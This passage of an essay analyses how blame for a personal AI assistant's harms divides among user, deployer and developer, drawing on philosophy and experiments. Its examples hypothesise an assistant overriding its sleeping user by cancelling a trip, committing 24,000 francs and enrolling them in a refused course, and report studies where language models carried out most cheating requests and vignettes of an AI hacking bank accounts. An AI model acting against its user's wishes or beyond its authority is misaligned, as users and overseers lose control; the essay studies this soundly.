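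Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, defends a wider gap. He argues that true autonomy breaks the causal link between a robot's act and its makers, so even a morally perfect company would have no say in what the robot did after release. On his view, if the manufacturer had some input into a particular act, the robot was not truly autonomous. This definition protects the argument but limits it to machines that, as Champagne says, nobody has built yet. The founder's assistant, by contrast, acted on a goal, settings, data and training that people had supplied.

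### Several gaps, or none

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the *culpability gap*, in which nobody deserves blame. In a *moral accountability gap*, people cannot explain to one another why they acted as they did. In a *public accountability gap*, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency. An *active responsibility gap* arises before any harm occurs, when the people who design or use a system are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unwilling to fulfil it.

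Suppose the organisers ring the founder to ask why their speaker has withdrawn, and the founder has no answer. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke complain that separating the ability to explain an act from blame for it confuses a debate whose urgent question is whom to hold accountable for the wrong. But even if everyone agreed that the deployer was to blame, the founder still could not tell the organisers why the speaker had withdrawn.

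Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's remedy is *meaningful human control*, which means designing the whole system of people and technology to fit the relevant human reasons and capacities. An assistant that acts on an idealised model of the founder might fit the founder's deepest reasons but not the founder's capacities, because the founder could still be unable to foresee, stop or explain what it does.

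In some apparent responsibility gaps, someone is responsible but we don't know who. The handbook chapter gives the example of stepping in chewing gum, where whoever dropped it is to blame but is long gone. Not knowing whose model ran the Davos errand is a problem of this kind. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) finds the existing concept defective and proposes replacing it with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

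Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as a dilemma. If we can trace responsibility to some person, there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not an appropriate target for blame either, then the demand for someone to blame was mistaken, so there is still no gap.

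How convincing this is depends on the definition of a responsibility gap. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, borrow one from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A gap occurs when something that can act but cannot be responsible does X, no one else is fully responsible for X, and a normal human who had done X would have been responsible. If a human assistant had bought the Davos sponsorship without asking, Heyneman would have had someone to blame. If he has no one to blame when software buys it, that is a difference Tigard's dilemma does not remove, though the dilemma does show that his frustration doesn't prove someone is responsible.

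### Whether a gap would matter

Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may arise but sees little reason to worry about them. As Champagne reports his view, a gap can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. Anyone who was careless can still be blamed, so companies still have an incentive to be careful.

Champagne's main reply is that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is. This argument is weak, since Königs could choose another word. Champagne's better point is that people usually infer a manufacturer's negligence from a harmful malfunction, and that inference fails if nobody can connect the malfunction to anything the manufacturer did. Königs's reassurance therefore depends on telling a careful designer from a careless one, which for a personal AI depends largely on the designer's records.

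The handbook chapter also argues that society could live with a responsibility gap. Blame helps to prevent further harm, but a programmer who repairs the system may prevent it just as well. Blame also affirms the dignity of victims, as do other practices such as funerals. Both points are sound, but the first depends on someone wanting to make the repair. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that people who can always find a legitimate excuse will put less effort into safety.

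Danaher argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. Many choices are tragic because the person will fail to meet a real obligation whatever they do. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients faces such a choice, and so, in a small way, does a donor who can support a deworming charity or a local homeless shelter but not both. Delegating the choice to another person makes that person bear the burden, but a machine may take it on without suffering. A donor who lets an assistant choose the charity may well feel relief, though one could still ask why they left the choice to software.

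Munch and colleagues think that responsibility gaps have some value even where no choice is tragic, because being responsible for a wrong is bad for the wrongdoer. In one of their examples, a parent learns that their daughter Anna has been in a fight but not whether she or the other girl started it. The parent has reason to hope that it wasn't Anna, even if nobody will ever find out. So if an AI and a human official would make equally many errors in deciding who receives public aid, one reason to prefer the AI is that it spares an official from doing wrong. Munch and colleagues accept that other reasons may outweigh this one in most real cases. Sparing the official does not help someone wrongly refused aid. They also set aside whether anyone can create a gap on purpose. A user who delegates an unpleasant act to avoid the blame has made a bad decision that others can trace.

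### Taking responsibility without fault

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues, contrary to the gap argument, that too many people are responsible. He considers the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be appalling if the driver told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that the driver is "strictly" answerable. A person is answerable in this sense if they caused a harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they fulfilled the duty perfectly. The driver's answer may simply be that he did his best and could not have prevented the death. Shoemaker disagrees that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgement the driver made.

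Kiener's argument relies on the legal philosopher John Gardner's claim that a reason still applies after someone fails to conform to it. A parent who could not take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. A driver who tried to avoid hitting anyone but failed has a reason to do the next best thing, which includes explaining to the victim's family what happened. The same applies to the engineers, testers and users behind a self-driving car that crashes. None of them can avoid answering by pointing to the others, because answerability is not divided among them, though some may have a stronger obligation to reply.

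Kiener's argument bears on Matthias's because Matthias was concerned with explanation as well as blame. Matthias began by saying that a responsible person either should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs or is open to reactions such as resentment, and he made both depend on control. If Kiener is right, Matthias's argument about explanation fails, because a designer can owe the founder an account of the declined trip without having controlled or foreseen it. His argument about resentment still holds where everyone took proper care.

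Trystan Goetze reached a similar position in 2022, arguing that computing professionals are morally entangled with the systems they build and should take responsibility for what those systems do, even when the professionals are not at fault. Parents do something like this when they apologise for a vase their toddler broke.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke place the responsibility on the user. They argue that nobody may act freely in society unless they can respect the same freedom in others and take the blame when they fail to. A machine can do neither, so it acts only by borrowing its user's right to act, and the user is accountable for how the machine uses that right. The proposal gives the organisers someone to complain to but does not show that the user deserves blame for an act no user would have expected. It fits the declined trip especially badly because the assistant defeated the founder's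 own plan by using the founder's right to withdraw.

### The user's control and foresight at each level

Matthias's argument has little force at level 1, since the founder chose the letter and its recipient. At level 2, the founder controls the goal and can foresee the usual ways of reaching it. A sponsorship costing tens of thousands of francs is harder to foresee, although anyone seeking a place on stage at an expensive event might expect somebody to ask for money.

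At level 3, the founder controls little more than whether the assistant may act on its predictions about a subject such as spending. The founder can foresee unwanted purchases in general but not which old receipt will lead to one. Foresight improves with experience, so a founder who changes nothing after one unwanted fee has less excuse for the next. Foresight also depends on what the designer has told users. If a deployer knows that personal data may improve predictions only slightly, but advertises an assistant that truly understands its user, it has encouraged misplaced trust and deserves blame that might otherwise have fallen on the user.

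The user's position is weakest at level 4. There the founder cannot predict what the assistant will do even by considering what they themselves want, and they also lose some control if the assistant discounts their objections.

Moving up the levels strengthens Matthias's premise about the operator but weakens his premise about the maker, at least for this kind of harm. Nobody at the company foresaw this particular refusal, but they built an assistant that would sometimes override its user, and they must have expected that it would sometimes be wrong to do so. Claiming they could not have known it would go against the user is therefore a poor excuse, though a responsibility gap is still possible if they took every reasonable precaution.

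The founder chose to delegate, but whether that makes them to blame for the refusal depends on what they understood they were delegating. Suppose a setting clearly said that the assistant might cancel engagements without asking, and offered to require approval instead. A founder who declined that offer knowingly risked disrupting other people's plans, and the organisers can fairly blame the founder when they are left without a speaker. If the deployer had labelled the same setting "smart scheduling", the founder would have agreed to little more than a rearranged calendar. Even in the clearer case, the founder never decided to stay at home, so they can be blamed, and can apologise, only for leaving the assistant unsupervised.

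### "Your better self would have approved"

At Level 4, but not at the lower levels, the designer can admit that the founder would have refused and still offer the defence that a wiser and better-informed founder would have agreed.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the classic objection to arguments of this kind in a 1973 essay on John Rawls. Rawls had defended principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they did not know their place in society. Dworkin replied that an agreement people would have made is no agreement at all. In his example, he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he did not know its value. That does not justify forcing him to sell at that price once he has learned what it is worth.

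A designer might answer that Dworkin's Monday self was ignorant, whereas the founder's better self knows more than the founder does. That would be a reason to take the better self's opinion seriously as advice, but it would not make that opinion consent. Only the founder could have consented, and the founder was asleep and wanted to go.

Still, people sometimes act rightly on wishes that nobody has expressed. A surgeon operates on an unconscious patient, and a neighbour breaks a window to turn off a burst pipe. Dworkin's own account leaves room for this. If card players find in the middle of a hand that a card is missing, one may say that they would all have agreed beforehand to abandon the hand. Saying this is a way of pointing out that abandoning the hand is fair, and that fairness, rather than any promise, justifies doing so. Similarly, the surgeon is morally justified because the patient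 is in danger, cannot answer and has given no sign of objecting.

They do not help the designer in the case of the declined trip. The invitation could have waited until morning, when the founder could have answered it, and the only wish the founder had expressed was to go. The defence would be much stronger if the founder were on a long flight, their child had just gone into hospital and the organisers needed an answer within the hour. But then the assistant would hardly need a model of the founder's ideals, because the founder, as they actually are, would cancel. A user can also give real consent in advance, for example by telling the assistant to refuse a third trip in any month, however much the user pleads, and refusing that trip is then level 1.

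The designer's claim is also harder to verify than the surgeon's. Anyone can examine the patient's injuries, but a designer who cites the founder's better self is citing the output of the same model that produced the refusal. Without independent support, such as a considered statement by the founder, that output is little evidence that the refusal was right.

If the defence succeeds anyway and declining the trip was justified, nobody deserves blame for it. There is then no responsibility gap, because a justified act does not call for blame. But that does not make the refusal the founder's act. Similarly, the patient did not perform the operation, and the surgeon has to explain it even if it saved the patient's life. A designer who appeals to the founder's better self is also giving reasons for the refusal, and so accepts that the reasons were the designer's to give. The organisers, who have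 lost a speaker, can reasonably ask for more than reasons, since whether staying at home was good for the founder is a separate question from what anyone owed the organisers.

If the founder wakes up, reads the message and is glad, they can adopt the decision from then on, and should probably be the one to apologise to the organisers. This approval is real, unlike the better self's, but it comes after the refusal, so it doesn't mean the founder decided to refuse during the night.

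## Dividing blame among user, deployer and developer

Several parties may each deserve some blame for a harm that no single one of them controlled or foresaw. Suppose the founder's assistant agrees overnight to a sponsorship of 24,000 francs, which the founder cannot afford. The developer had not trained the model to ask before making large commitments, the deployer had set no spending cap, and the founder had left the approval setting off. Any one of these safeguards would have stopped the deal, so each party can truthfully say that either of the others could have prevented it.

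### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Thompson thought that the usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official's conduct helped cause the outcome and whether that official could have acted otherwise.

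The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, returns to the four levels at which she found it. First, nobody in a software company makes all the decisions. Second, separate groups of engineers write separate parts of a program, often using code from elsewhere. Third, the finished program depends on other programs. Fourth, the hardware may also be at fault.

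The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) cites the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, contributing to three deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them, much as a user might approve an assistant's requests without reading them.

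Machine learning has since added more contributors. Cooper and colleagues explain that a company often starts from a general-purpose model trained by another company, and that model is already the work of many people. If the model fails at a particular job, the developer may be to blame for not stating what it was suitable for, or the deployer for not checking.

The phrase "many hands" covers two difficulties, which call for different remedies. The first is that sometimes nobody can find out who did what. For instance, outsiders cannot tell whose model ran the Davos errand. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harms through reused models as a technical challenge that people can meet. But Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, think it may be practically impossible to identify one responsible party when an agent is built on open-source code from contributors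 around the world. Even then, a user who bought the assistant would normally know which company sold it.

In other cases investigators know what everybody did, but nobody did enough to deserve the blame. This is the problem of many hands. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (Ibo van de Poel and co-authors, 2015) defines it as a case where it is reasonable to hold a group morally responsible for an outcome, but not any of its members. An earlier paper, *The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011), uses climate change as its example. A perfect log of the sponsorship deal would not solve the problem, because it would show only three modest omissions and a large bill.

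Braham and van Hees (2009) argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in such cases. Individual responsibility can seem to fall short because people accept the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. Thompson (2017) rejects that excuse in *Designing Responsibility* because, if it works for one person, it also works for everyone who could have taken that person's place, and then nobody is responsible. He accepts, however, that the harm an organisation does can exceed the sum of its members' faults.

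### Measuring responsibility

Causation is usually all or nothing, since an act either helped cause an outcome or did not. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, introduce degrees by asking how close the outcome came to depending on one actor. An actor's *degree of responsibility* is

1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that actor. An actor who was not a cause at all scores 0.

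Suppose a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5. Any of the six supporters could have reversed the result by switching, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five voters would have to switch before one more switch could reverse the result, so *k* is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

In the sponsorship deal, the founder's approval setting would have stopped the deal with nothing else changed, so *k* is 0 and the founder scores 1. The deployer also scores 1 for the missing cap, and the developer 1 for the missing training. The scores add up to 3 because they are not shares of a fixed total. Each party could have prevented the whole harm, and blaming the other two does not lower anyone's score.

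Now suppose the assistant does ask for approval. The deployer's approval screen wrongly shows the price as 2,400 francs, and the founder taps "accept" without reading it. Either lapse is enough for the harm, since the founder would have accepted the wrong price even after reading it, and would have missed the right price by not reading it. The harm depends on each lapse only once the other is corrected, so *k* is 1 for both the deployer and the founder, and each scores 1/2.

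Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they measure, and a value of 1/2 should not be read as half the guilt. The essay *Who Is Responsible* considers two assassins who agree to shoot their victim at the same moment, and argues that neither is less responsible just because the other's bullet would have been enough. Otherwise people could escape blame for a crime by recruiting one more accomplice than it required. Similarly, if 1/2 meant half the guilt, a deployer could halve its guilt by attracting careless customers.

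The same arithmetic applies to preventing the deal. When all three safeguards are in place, two would have to fail before the founder's safety depended on the third, so each safeguard scores only 1/3. Each party may then feel, with some reason, that it can drop its own safeguard. If all three do, each scores 1 for the harm.

A score also depends on the causal model behind it. Halpern (2014) notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that a model with no variable for smoking cannot show that smoking caused someone's cancer. A deployer could treat the lack of a spending cap as part of how the product works, leave it out of the model, and find that the founder's side could have changed only the approval setting. Halpern sees an advantage in making people argue about which model better describes the world. That argument is worth having here because the deployer could have added a cap.

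### From responsibility to blame

So far the scores have ignored what anybody believed. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a *degree of blame*, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what the actor believed beforehand:

degree of blame = Σ Pr(*s*) × (degree of responsibility in *s*)

Here *s* ranges over the situations the actor considered possible, and Pr(*s*) is the probability the actor gave to each. In one of their examples, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and no marksman knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

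People can be careless in forming their beliefs. A doctor who knows nothing of a drug's side effects may assign zero probability to the drug killing the patient, and then has a degree of blame of 0. A lawyer might reply that the doctor should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure, and calculate the blame from what the doctor would then have believed. It is fairer to apply this standard to designers too, because otherwise a company could avoid blame by never measuring how often its assistant makes mistakes.

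A party's degree of blame can be much lower than its degree of responsibility when each party relies on the others' safeguards. Suppose each party thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant will accept a ruinous deal if nothing stops it, and a 10% chance that each of the other two safeguards is missing. If these events are independent, each party's degree of blame is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005. The total for all three is only 0.015, although each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

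But the deployer had no good reason for that trust. It could have tested whether the model asked before making large commitments, and it could see that the founder's approval setting was off. If it had done both, it would have known that the other safeguards were missing, and its degree of blame would have been 0.5. The developer may have had no way to see either the cap or the founder's setting, so its low degree of blame is easier to defend, unless it knew that deployers often sold assistants without caps.

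### How blame changes with the level of extrapolation

To compare the four levels, suppose that the same three safeguards are missing at each level and that all three parties know this, or should. Each time, the assistant again commits the founder to 24,000 francs they cannot afford, but for a different reason. If this happens, each party's degree of responsibility is 1, so its degree of blame equals the probability it should have given to a harmful commitment of that kind. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

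| Level | What the AI does | User | Deployer | Developer | User's part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buys a named package that the founder ordered without checking the price | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 75% |
| 2 | Buys a sponsorship as a way of getting a speaking slot | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 3 | Buys a sponsorship because the founder has bought others | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 20% |
| 4 | Enrols the founder in a speaking course they have turned down, because a better-informed founder would supposedly want it | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 7% |

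The figures are based on the assumption that users foresee less at higher levels and designers foresee more. The developer's figures never exceed the deployer's, because the developer knows less about how deployers use its model. But if the developer trained the model to judge what users would ideally want, it should expect some harmful mistakes at level 4 too.

These results follow from the assumed probabilities, so they do not prove that blame shifts towards the designer. Someone who thinks users fully understand what a level-4 assistant will do should put a higher number in the user's column.

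The total also rises, from 0.8 at level 1 to 1.5 at level 4, so the founder's blame can grow without anyone else's shrinking. If the deployer had clearly warned the founder that the assistant might buy things the founder had refused, and the founder had left approval off anyway, the founder's figure at level 4 might be 0.8 instead of 0.1. The deployer's would still be 0.8, because the ignored warning did not make the purchase less likely. On this measure, a warning can increase the user's blame without reducing the designer's.

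Whether a harm was foreseeable depends partly on how it is described. If an assistant makes a ruinous purchase for one user in a thousand each year, the founder has a 0.1% risk of it in a given year. A deployer with 10,000 such users can be more than 99.99% sure that at least one will be harmed that year, assuming the cases are independent. Thompson argues that an executive need not have foreseen a subordinate's particular mistake, as long as mistakes of that kind were probable. That supports judging the deployer by the harm it should expect across all its users.

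On its own, however, that standard is too broad. With enough users, a deployer can also be nearly certain that somebody will order an expensive package without checking the price. Its degree of blame would then be close to 1 even at level 1, where most people would mainly blame the user. Whether the deployer deserves that blame depends on whether it had a duty to protect users from that kind of mistake, which the measure does not take into account.

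### What the measure leaves out

Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives they had, both of which matter to moral blame. For a personal AI, the most important omissions are role, duty, benefit and the power to change the system.

Suppose a friend of the founder knew the password and could have switched on the approval setting that evening. If the model includes the friend, the friend scores 1, the same as the deployer. But the friend had no duty to check the founder's software, while the deployer was selling a product that could spend the founder's money. Thompson similarly argues that an executive who neglected a duty can be one of the most important causes of an oil spill, even if the executive contributed less to it than the workers on the rig.

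How people should judge a lapse also depends on how much the responsible party gained from it. A deployer might leave out a spending cap because it had not thought of one, or because it earned a commission on every purchase. Its degree of responsibility would be 1 in both cases. A user who left approval off to save a few taps gained very little compared with a deployer that earned commissions.

The measure also doesn't reflect how much each party contributed when every contribution was necessary. Chockler and Halpern describe a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another person dumps 100. They give each person a score of 1/2, though by their own definition it should be 1, since removing either load would have kept the porch standing. They suggest giving the variables different weights so that the first person scores higher. But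 the weights only affect the other changes counted in *k*, so they make no difference when no other changes are needed. In the sponsorship deal, weighting the developer's training more heavily than the founder's setting would still leave both at 1.

The power to change the system matters most after a harm has occurred. The founder can change one setting in one account, while the deployer can add a cap for every user overnight. Thompson calls the obligation that comes with this power *design responsibility*. People who know that a structure is defective and can correct it are responsible for the harm that follows if they do nothing, even when many others contributed. But the people who designed a structure may have left, and those who know of a defect often lack the authority to fix it. Thompson therefore wants organisations to name in advance the people who will monitor the structure and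 correct it.

A deployer could do this by making one person responsible for deciding when the assistant may act without asking. After the first unwanted sponsorship, that person would have to review the lack of a cap, and after a second it would be clear whom to ask. Thompson wants such overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, but admits that these requirements conflict. Someone who knows the assistant well enough to find its faults probably works closely with the people who built it.

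### Finding evidence of fault in the AI's design

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a method for courts to assess fault as well as causation. Courts would use a graph of the causal links among people, companies and AI systems to trace and apportion culpability among developers, fine-tuners (companies that train an existing model further), deployers and users. In the paper's main example, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and the AI creates several other AIs that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for copying, and none of the AIs can be a defendant.

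In their graph, Mukherjee and Chang use three features of an AI's design to assess the fault of the people behind it. The AI's goals are evidence of what those people intended, its predictions are evidence of what they should have foreseen, and its safeguards are evidence of the care they took. Mukherjee and Chang do not claim that the AI itself has intentions or deserves blame.

In the sponsorship case, a court would first look at what the designer had trained or instructed the assistant to achieve. Rewarding it for completing errands whatever the consequences would suggest the designer was reckless, while building it to steer users towards sponsors who paid the deployer would suggest something closer to intent. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility would be the same in both cases.

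Mukherjee and Chang assess the safeguards using a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. A party is careless to skip a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the harm's size. Suppose a spending cap costs 5 francs a year per user in engineering and inconvenience, and without it one user in a thousand loses 24,000 francs. The expected loss is 24 francs per user, so leaving out the cap would be careless. These figures are also invented, but a deployer could estimate real ones from its own records.

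More controversially, Mukherjee and Chang argue that a developer cannot call a harm unforeseeable if its own system predicted it. At level 4, the assistant may well have predicted that the founder would object to the speaking course, and bought it anyway. The developer could have avoided this harm without anyone reading the prediction, by programming the assistant to stop and ask whenever it predicted an objection. It is therefore not a good excuse that nobody at the company read it.

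All three features belong to the AI, so they provide better evidence about designers than about users. To judge the founder, a court would still need to know what the founder asked for, which settings they chose and what the deployer told them. If courts relied on predictions in the logs, designers would have a reason to keep fewer logs, unless courts also treated missing records as evidence of carelessness.

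## How people assign blame in experiments

Jurors and angry customers blame someone without first calculating degrees of responsibility, and users rarely think about blame when they delegate. Experiments can show how people behave when they assign blame and when they delegate, but not who deserves the blame, because people may blame the wrong party.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) argue that it is unreasonable to expect drivers to stay vigilant and take over at once when the automation fails. People still seem to hold the driver primarily responsible for the crash. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this kind of position a "moral crumple zone", because a human operator with little control can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a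 collision.

Other results on cars are mixed. Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that when a human and an automated system shared the driving and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated system less, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* that people blamed an automated vehicle more than a human driver.

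### How vague delegation changes the person who delegates

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. Each participant saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which paid 35 cents if reported honestly and 60 cents if reported as ten sixes.

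In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reports to a simple program in one of three ways:

- **Rules.** The participant stated which number the program should report for each possible roll.
- **Training examples.** The participant chose one of three sets of past reports, which were always accurate, sometimes inflated or always 6.
- **A goal.** The participant set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

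About 95% of people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who delegated with rules, 50% with training examples and 15% with a goal. In a second study of 801 people, everyone outside the self-reporting group could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they behaved almost exactly like the delegators in the first study. The goal condition used a strict definition of honesty, in which anyone who moved the dial even one position away from "maximize accuracy" counted as cheating to some extent. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

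Participants who cheated by writing rules had to write down the lie, for example that the program should report a 1 as a 6, while those using the dial only had to set it toward more money. The program then changed randomly chosen rolls until the total reached the dial's target, so the participant received the extra cents without having asked for any particular false report. Köbis and colleagues suggest that this makes cheating morally easier, because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. This is plausible but unconfirmed, since they also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern.

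A founder who tells an assistant to get the best price could benefit in the same way if the assistant lies to a seller. The founder could truthfully say "I never told it to lie," but that would be a weak excuse if they expected the lie. In the experiment, the only way to raise the profit was to misreport the rolls, so anyone who chose "maximize profit" had good reason to expect false reports. These participants are therefore easier to blame than a user whose assistant does something unexpected.

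The 15% figure may not apply to assistants that take instructions in ordinary language. When Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write such instructions, the writers classified about 25% of them as requests to cheat, similar to the rate with explicit rules. Outside raters put the figure at 40%. People asked for no more cheating from a machine than from a human in this task. In a second task, they reported income subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, and on average they meant machines to declare slightly less of it (82.9%) than humans (85.0%). An assistant with a dial for how aggressively it should bargain might have a larger effect than one that takes written requests.

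The human and AI agents that received the instructions differed much more. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat fully, although they lost money by refusing. The four language models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. Newer models may behave differently. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions. A human assistant can refuse a bad request out of conscience, without any help from an employer, but an AI refuses only if its designer has given it some tendency to do so. The designer therefore shares the blame when a user gains from a lie that a human assistant would probably have refused to tell.

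Users can object to an AI's actions even when it does the job well. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students gave tasks to a general-purpose AI agent. All of them identified the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of an email task, although most thought the email was adequate or good. The paper calls this combination "delegation regret". Twenty students are too few to show how common it is, but their reaction gives designers reason to doubt that users will forgive every unauthorised act that turns out well.

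### Credit and blame for personalised text

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, studied how people judge someone who uses an AI trained on that person's own work. In 2023 they gave 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore a story about Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. Robin had written the post without AI, with a standard language model, or with a model trained further on Robin's earlier writing. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100. Because of a programming error, the results from Singapore covered only the two AI versions.

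For the useful post, participants gave Robin more credit for using the personalised model than for using the standard one, by 14 points in the United Kingdom and 18 in both the United States and Singapore. The difference in China was 5 points and not statistically significant. In the three countries where the experiment included a handwritten version, Robin got about as much credit for using the personalised model as for writing the post by hand.

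Personalisation made little difference to blame for the harmful post. The only significant difference was in China, where participants gave Robin 5 points more blame for using the personalised model. This difference disappeared after Earp and colleagues adjusted for participants' experience of AI and attitudes to technology. British participants blamed Robin more for using either model than for writing the post by hand. Many comments about the harmful post said that Robin should have checked it more carefully.

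If an AI knows its user well, the user might therefore get more credit for its successes but no more blame for its failures. However, some participants credited Robin because the personalised model drew on Robin's own work. A founder puts no comparable effort into the receipts an assistant uses to predict a preference, so observers might give the founder less credit. Robin also had a chance to read the post and chose to publish it, whereas a founder who is asleep when the assistant accepts a deal can't review it first. The results on blame therefore apply better to a user who carelessly approves an act.

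Later research found a similar effect on credit in art. In two studies with 774 British participants, *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* found that personalisation increased the credit people gave an artist and their sense that the artist was the author. Users seem to judge their own part differently. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) reports that people felt more ownership of AI-generated text when they felt more in control of it. They generally did not consider themselves its authors, but often did not publicly credit the AI, whether or not the AI was personalised.

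### Blame when the AI chooses the means

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested how blame changes when the user gives less specific instructions. In its stories, an AI hacks hundreds of bank accounts after an exchange with a user, Henry Brown. In one version, Brown tells it to make money by breaking into the accounts. In another, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and it decides to hack the bank. In a third, Brown mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI starts pursuing money and influence for itself.

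About 160 people from the United Kingdom and the United States each read one version and rated how much Brown and the AI were each to blame, from 0 to 100. Another 160 or so read one of two versions that also included the developer. The table gives the average ratings.

| What Brown asked for | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from hacking the bank | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
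| Money, by unspecified means | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| Nothing; the AI chose its own goal | 49 | 73 | Not in the story |
| Money from hacking the bank | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Money, by unspecified means | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Brown's blame falls by 37 points when he leaves the means to the AI. However, in the first story he is malicious and orders a crime, while in the second he makes an innocent request, so the fall reflects his better intentions as well as his vaguer instruction. His blame hardly changes when the AI also chooses the goal. That might mean people mainly ask whether the user chose the harmful act, but with only about 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real ten-point difference.

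The developer's high blame ratings are unsurprising, since Carro and Lagnado made it careless in both stories. It had either ignored a security test showing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks or failed to test the system properly. They argue that the ratings run counter to the responsibility gap, because people still blamed a human party for what an autonomous AI did. But that gap concerns cases in which nobody deserves blame, and a developer that skipped proper tests may well deserve it.

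Including the developer also reduced Brown's blame for the vague request from 50 to 36, even though in this version he left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping. The ratings did not have to add up to 100, so including the developer did not automatically lower his score. The two scores came from separate groups, and the difference was only just statistically significant. In another study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. Brown's blame was then 28, though his request was the same. A designer's technical account of how its product works might therefore reduce the blame people assign to the user.

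People also blamed a human more than an AI for the same decision. When the AI asked Brown to generate money quickly and he decided to hack the bank, his blame averaged 94, compared with 74 for the AI in the original story. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave people a story about dangerous health advice from "Dr. AI" and found that describing the AI as an agent or as an instrument affected how they assigned responsibility.

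*Don't blame me* (2026) examined human oversight of an automated system. The actions available to the overseer affected how responsible participants thought the overseer and the system were, but didn't significantly affect how responsible they thought the developer was. If people judge personal AIs the same way, adding or removing an approval button could change how much they blame the user without changing how much they blame the designer.

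### What happens when jurors cannot blame the AI

People can blame an AI in ratings like these, but a court cannot make an AI pay. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign the AI's share of the blame when they can no longer blame the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases and divide 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and its deployer, which had also developed it. The participants then divided the fault again after learning that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear any.

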